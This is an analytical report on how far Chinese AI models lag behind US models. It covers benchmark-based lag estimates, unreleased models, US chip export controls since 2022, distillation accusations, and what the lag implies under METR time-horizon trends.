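Estimates made by different methods cannot reliably show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. For example, Epoch's estimates of 3.5 months in 2025 and 4 months in 2026 used different rules for averaging and matching. The table therefore includes only series whose method stayed the same.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until a Chinese model outscored a US one, on Epoch AI's May 2026 scores | o1-preview 130, o1 220 | o3 286, GPT-5 256 | Up, then slightly down |
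| Lag at release on the Progress Index, by Raschka's count | DeepSeek-R1 130 days | Kimi K3 95 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days | Down |
| Score thresholds on 17 benchmarks | Lowest around January 2025 | 8–10 months (private), 4–6 months (public) in spring 2026 | Up |
| Cybersecurity tests by UK AISI | 6–10 months, for models from January to September 2025 | 4–7 months, for V4 and GLM-5.2 | Down |

The drop in CAISI's estimated lag, from 8 months for V4 to 6 for GLM-5.2, doesn't belong in the table because CAISI changed its test suite between the two evaluations. The later results no longer include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly. GLM-5.2 scored no better than V4 on PortBench.

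The lag most likely grew after R1, through most of 2025, and began to shrink in 2026. The 17-benchmark comparison supports the earlier growth, but it ends before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. Epoch's September scores also suggest recent narrowing, with a lag of 144 days for K3 and 210 for GLM-5.2, though K3's score is uncertain. The evidence for this narrowing comes from three separate sets of tests but only a handful of models.

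Score gaps have also narrowed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence figures based on the public LiveBench ranking. The gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. But a percentage gap on a test with a maximum score tends to shrink as both sides approach the maximum, even if the follower is still as many months behind.

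Forecasts are even less reliable. When scaling01 extended the trends in July, the projection had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but never on Epoch's index.

### Unreleased models

Once the time that finished models wait for release is counted, the interval between two laboratories reaching the same level is

true lag = lag between releases + time the leader held its model − time the follower held its model

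If a Chinese model comes out 150 days after its American equivalent, and the American company held its model for 100 days before release and the Chinese company for 30, the true lag is 220 days. If both companies held their models for equally long, the gap between the release dates equals the true lag.

The lag measured this way starts when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's, so a stronger unreleased model does not by itself lengthen it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, was far ahead of Kimi K3, but K3's lag was still measured from the earlier, weaker American models that matched it. Mythos Preview did increase the score gap, and it affects how long China needs to catch up with the best existing model.

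That catch-up can now be roughly timed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 notes that its employees had been using a version since 24 February. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, was about equally capable. It scored 160 on Epoch's index, and scaling01 estimates 161 for Mythos Preview. A Chinese open-weight model had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by 4 November at the latest, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, since Raschka counts that model's lag from the later Fable 5.1. That date is 148 days after Fable 5's release, 211 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 253 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, in which case 253 days is too long.

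In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not reach Mythos Preview's level until March 2027. That projection used Epoch's index, so K3.1 Pro's result on the Progress Index doesn't strictly refute it.

American companies probably wait longer on average than Chinese ones to release their models, partly because they do more safety testing, which scaling01 guesses could add a month to the gap. If so, the published lags understate the gap between what each side can build. They would overstate it if a Chinese company were holding back a much stronger model.

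## What the lag implies for export controls

Supporters and critics of the US export controls both cite the lag as evidence, but a shortage of chips is only one possible influence on its length. Chinese laboratories also have less money than American ones, and they can learn from what American laboratories publish and sell.

### The controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking items, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a version of its H100 chip for China with slower connections between chips. A second rule, in October 2023, banned the H800 as well. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's processing power but enough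 fast memory to run trained models well.

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales, and in July it said it would grant the licences. On 8 December it announced that it would also allow sales of the much stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews applications for H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year. Egypt Independent reported that China did not immediately approve the imports.

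None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that could not import the hardware. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

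*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, which is small for a training cluster. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, which would take 750 H100s about a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The US also still bans sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

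### How a follower catches up with fewer chips

Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, V4 took about a seventh of the computing power. CAISI judged the two models about equally capable. The ratio was similar for the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, though the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. These numbers leave out the experiments before a final training run, and those experiments take up most of a laboratory's computing budget.

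Some of the saving comes simply from going later. Training methods improve, so the computing power needed to reach a given level keeps falling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that costs fall about fourfold a year. V4 came out 260 days after GPT-5, and over that time the cost would have fallen by

4^(260/365) ≈ 2.7

Dividing the sevenfold difference by 2.7 leaves a factor of about 2.5 to explain. This figure is very rough. If the GPT-5 estimate is double the true value, hardly anything is left to explain, and if it is half the true value, the remaining factor is about 5.

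Published methods and the knowledge that an approach works probably explain part of the rest. Once OpenAI showed with o1 that reinforcement learning worked, other laboratories knew where to focus their effort. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

Epoch AI doubts that copying of this kind can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would keep advancing. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

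Distillation favours the follower more clearly. A developer trains a model on answers from a stronger one, gaining some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family in this way. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against R1's 79.8%, but the version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI concludes that distillation may cut the computing power needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The distilled model still needs reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Epoch also thinks distilled models may be more closely fitted to particular benchmarks, which would help explain why Chinese models do better on public tests than on held-out ones.

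American companies say that Chinese laboratories have distilled their models on a large scale without permission. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In September it linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. At an average of 1,000 tokens each, 23 million exchanges would provide 23 billion tokens. According to Epoch, about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

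The companies have said little in reply. Moonshot did not immediately respond when Reuters reported in November that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. DeepSeek gave a fuller answer in its R1 paper, where Guo and colleagues wrote that they had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique in the industry. It is widely accepted for companies to distil their own models, but the American complaint is about distilling a competitor's model without consent.

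Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in these accusations, but some evidence from the Chinese side supports them. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that new safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, which suggests that distillation had been helping. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a separate Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

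If the lag depends on distillation, it would also change with what American companies do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities that Chinese laboratories build themselves from those they derive from the US, and ask what would happen to the gap if American companies deliberately slowed down. Chinese laboratories would have more time to catch up but weaker models to learn from.

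### Whether a short lag shows that the controls failed

The case for failure has three premises:

1. Washington introduced the controls to keep Chinese AI well behind American AI.
2. The American lead was years long when the controls began and is now only months long.
3. The lead would not have shrunk this much if the controls had worked.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has been the best-known critic of the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure, and that November he wrote that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI", as Cryptopolitan reported. Nvidia also argues that the US should win over developers worldwide. If Chinese developers have to use Chinese chips, they may write software for those chips that catches on elsewhere and weakens Nvidia's platform. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips, but the worry is reasonable. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip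 Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said tighter restrictions give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chipmaking.

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, and that by July 2026 it seemed to have shrunk to weeks. "Weeks" is too short, since even the smallest measured gap is about two months. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief AI scientist, as saying that the gap may be widening because American companies hold back many of their models.

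The third premise is the weakest, because nobody has observed the lag without export controls. Chinese models might have caught up by now if their developers had been able to buy any chip they wanted. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* reports the view of Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that the controls have slowed the expansion of Chinese AI but not stopped it.

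Which chips Chinese laboratories used also matters. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the second rule. In his essay, Amodei argued that DeepSeek had a mix of chips the US had not banned, chips shipped before a ban and chips that were probably smuggled. He concluded that R1 was not evidence that the controls had failed. For the later Kimi K3, The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive, as Cornelißen notes. By SemiAnalysis's count, restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). So the short lag shows that enforcement failed, but it does not show how far behind Chinese laboratories would be without the chips.

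The lag also does not measure how many people a laboratory can serve. A company can use most of its chips to develop one excellent model and have too few left to run it for customers. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 because it was short of computing power. Benchmarks would not show such a shortage, but it counts as an effect of a policy meant to limit the use of AI as well as its development.

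If a short lag is taken to mean that chips got past the controls, and a long lag that the controls worked, then no lag could count as evidence against the controls. Anyone who uses these replies to defend the controls should be able to say what result would change their mind.

### Whether the remaining lag shows that they work

Supporters of the controls can argue that Chinese models still trail US models because Chinese developers have less computing power, and that they have less because of the controls.

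There is good evidence for the last two steps. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the performance and production of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. He found that Huawei was not becoming a serious rival and argued for keeping the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

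DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it, but other Chinese laboratories are short of money. Kyle Chan, a China specialist who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said that both export controls and limited capital restrict their access to computing power, particularly for start-ups. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lifting the controls would not have given the two companies the money to match that spending. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, which helps them recruit.

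The timing also makes it hard to attribute the lag to the controls alone. The US was ahead before the controls could have had much effect. On Epoch AI's index, the lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, a year and a half after the first rule, and then fell sharply even though the rules had become stricter. The controls may have held China back until then, but the index can't be used to check this because its comparison of the two countries starts in 2023 and so doesn't cover the period before the first rule.

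Amodei's essay offers one explanation for the fall. In early 2025 reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and a small amount of spending brought large gains, so several companies could briefly reach a similar level. He expected the advantage of having more chips to return as everyone spent more. The lag did grow through most of 2025, as he expected. It seems to have narrowed again in 2026, which his argument doesn't explain, though rented chips and distillation could.

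The November 2026 rule is a more direct test, because it cut off one source of chips on a known date. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips abroad and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to them entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. If no better Chinese open-weight model appeared before it, the running lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach about ten months. That is a pessimistic case for China, since Z.ai hopes to release its next model, GLM-5.5, sooner and has opened part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

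Even this test is confounded, because American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time. One of Reuters' sources blamed those safeguards for part of GLM-5.5's delay, which began before the rule did. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported that Tencent has also postponed its next model. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, the rule and the safeguards will both be plausible causes.

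### How much a few months matter

A third argument is that the lag is worth having even though it is short. If AI improves very quickly, models released a few months apart will differ considerably in ability, and if the better models bring military or scientific advantages, a country would want them first. Amodei made this case in January 2025. He expected that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027, and that a country with even a temporary lead could use such systems to extend it.

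METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a lag of L months means the leader's time horizon is 2^(L/3.6) times the follower's. The last column instead uses the doubling time of about seven months that METR reported in March 2025.

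| Lag | Ratio at 3.6 months | Follower's time horizon if the leader's is 27 hours | Ratio at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 18 hours | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 6 hours | 2.2 |

An eight-month lag now represents a larger gap in capability than it did in early 2025, so a country could keep its lag constant in months and still fall further behind in what its models can do.

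The conversion assumes that Chinese models follow the same curve as American ones, only later, that progress continues at the present rate, and that a lag measured on general benchmarks also holds for METR's tasks, which are largely software. CAISI's tests suggest that Chinese models do worse on long tasks with tools, in which case the table understates the difference. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as useful, since much of what people want from AI takes a few minutes.

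Critics of the third argument say that adoption and price matter more than a lead of a few months. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has described how open models could strengthen Chinese industry, and its *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts this strategy with the American bet on frontier models that need enormous computing power. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet could be losing ground to the cheaper alternative. A factory that wants to sort parts or answer customers' questions has little reason to pay many times more for the best model. The critics' argument is strongest for this kind of ordinary commercial work, because the best model may be worth almost any price for hacking or research.

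Chip controls limit how many people Chinese companies can serve from their own data centres, which slows adoption of their models inside China. They do much less to slow the spread of Chinese models elsewhere, because a company in Brazil or Germany can download the weights and run them on chips it already owns.
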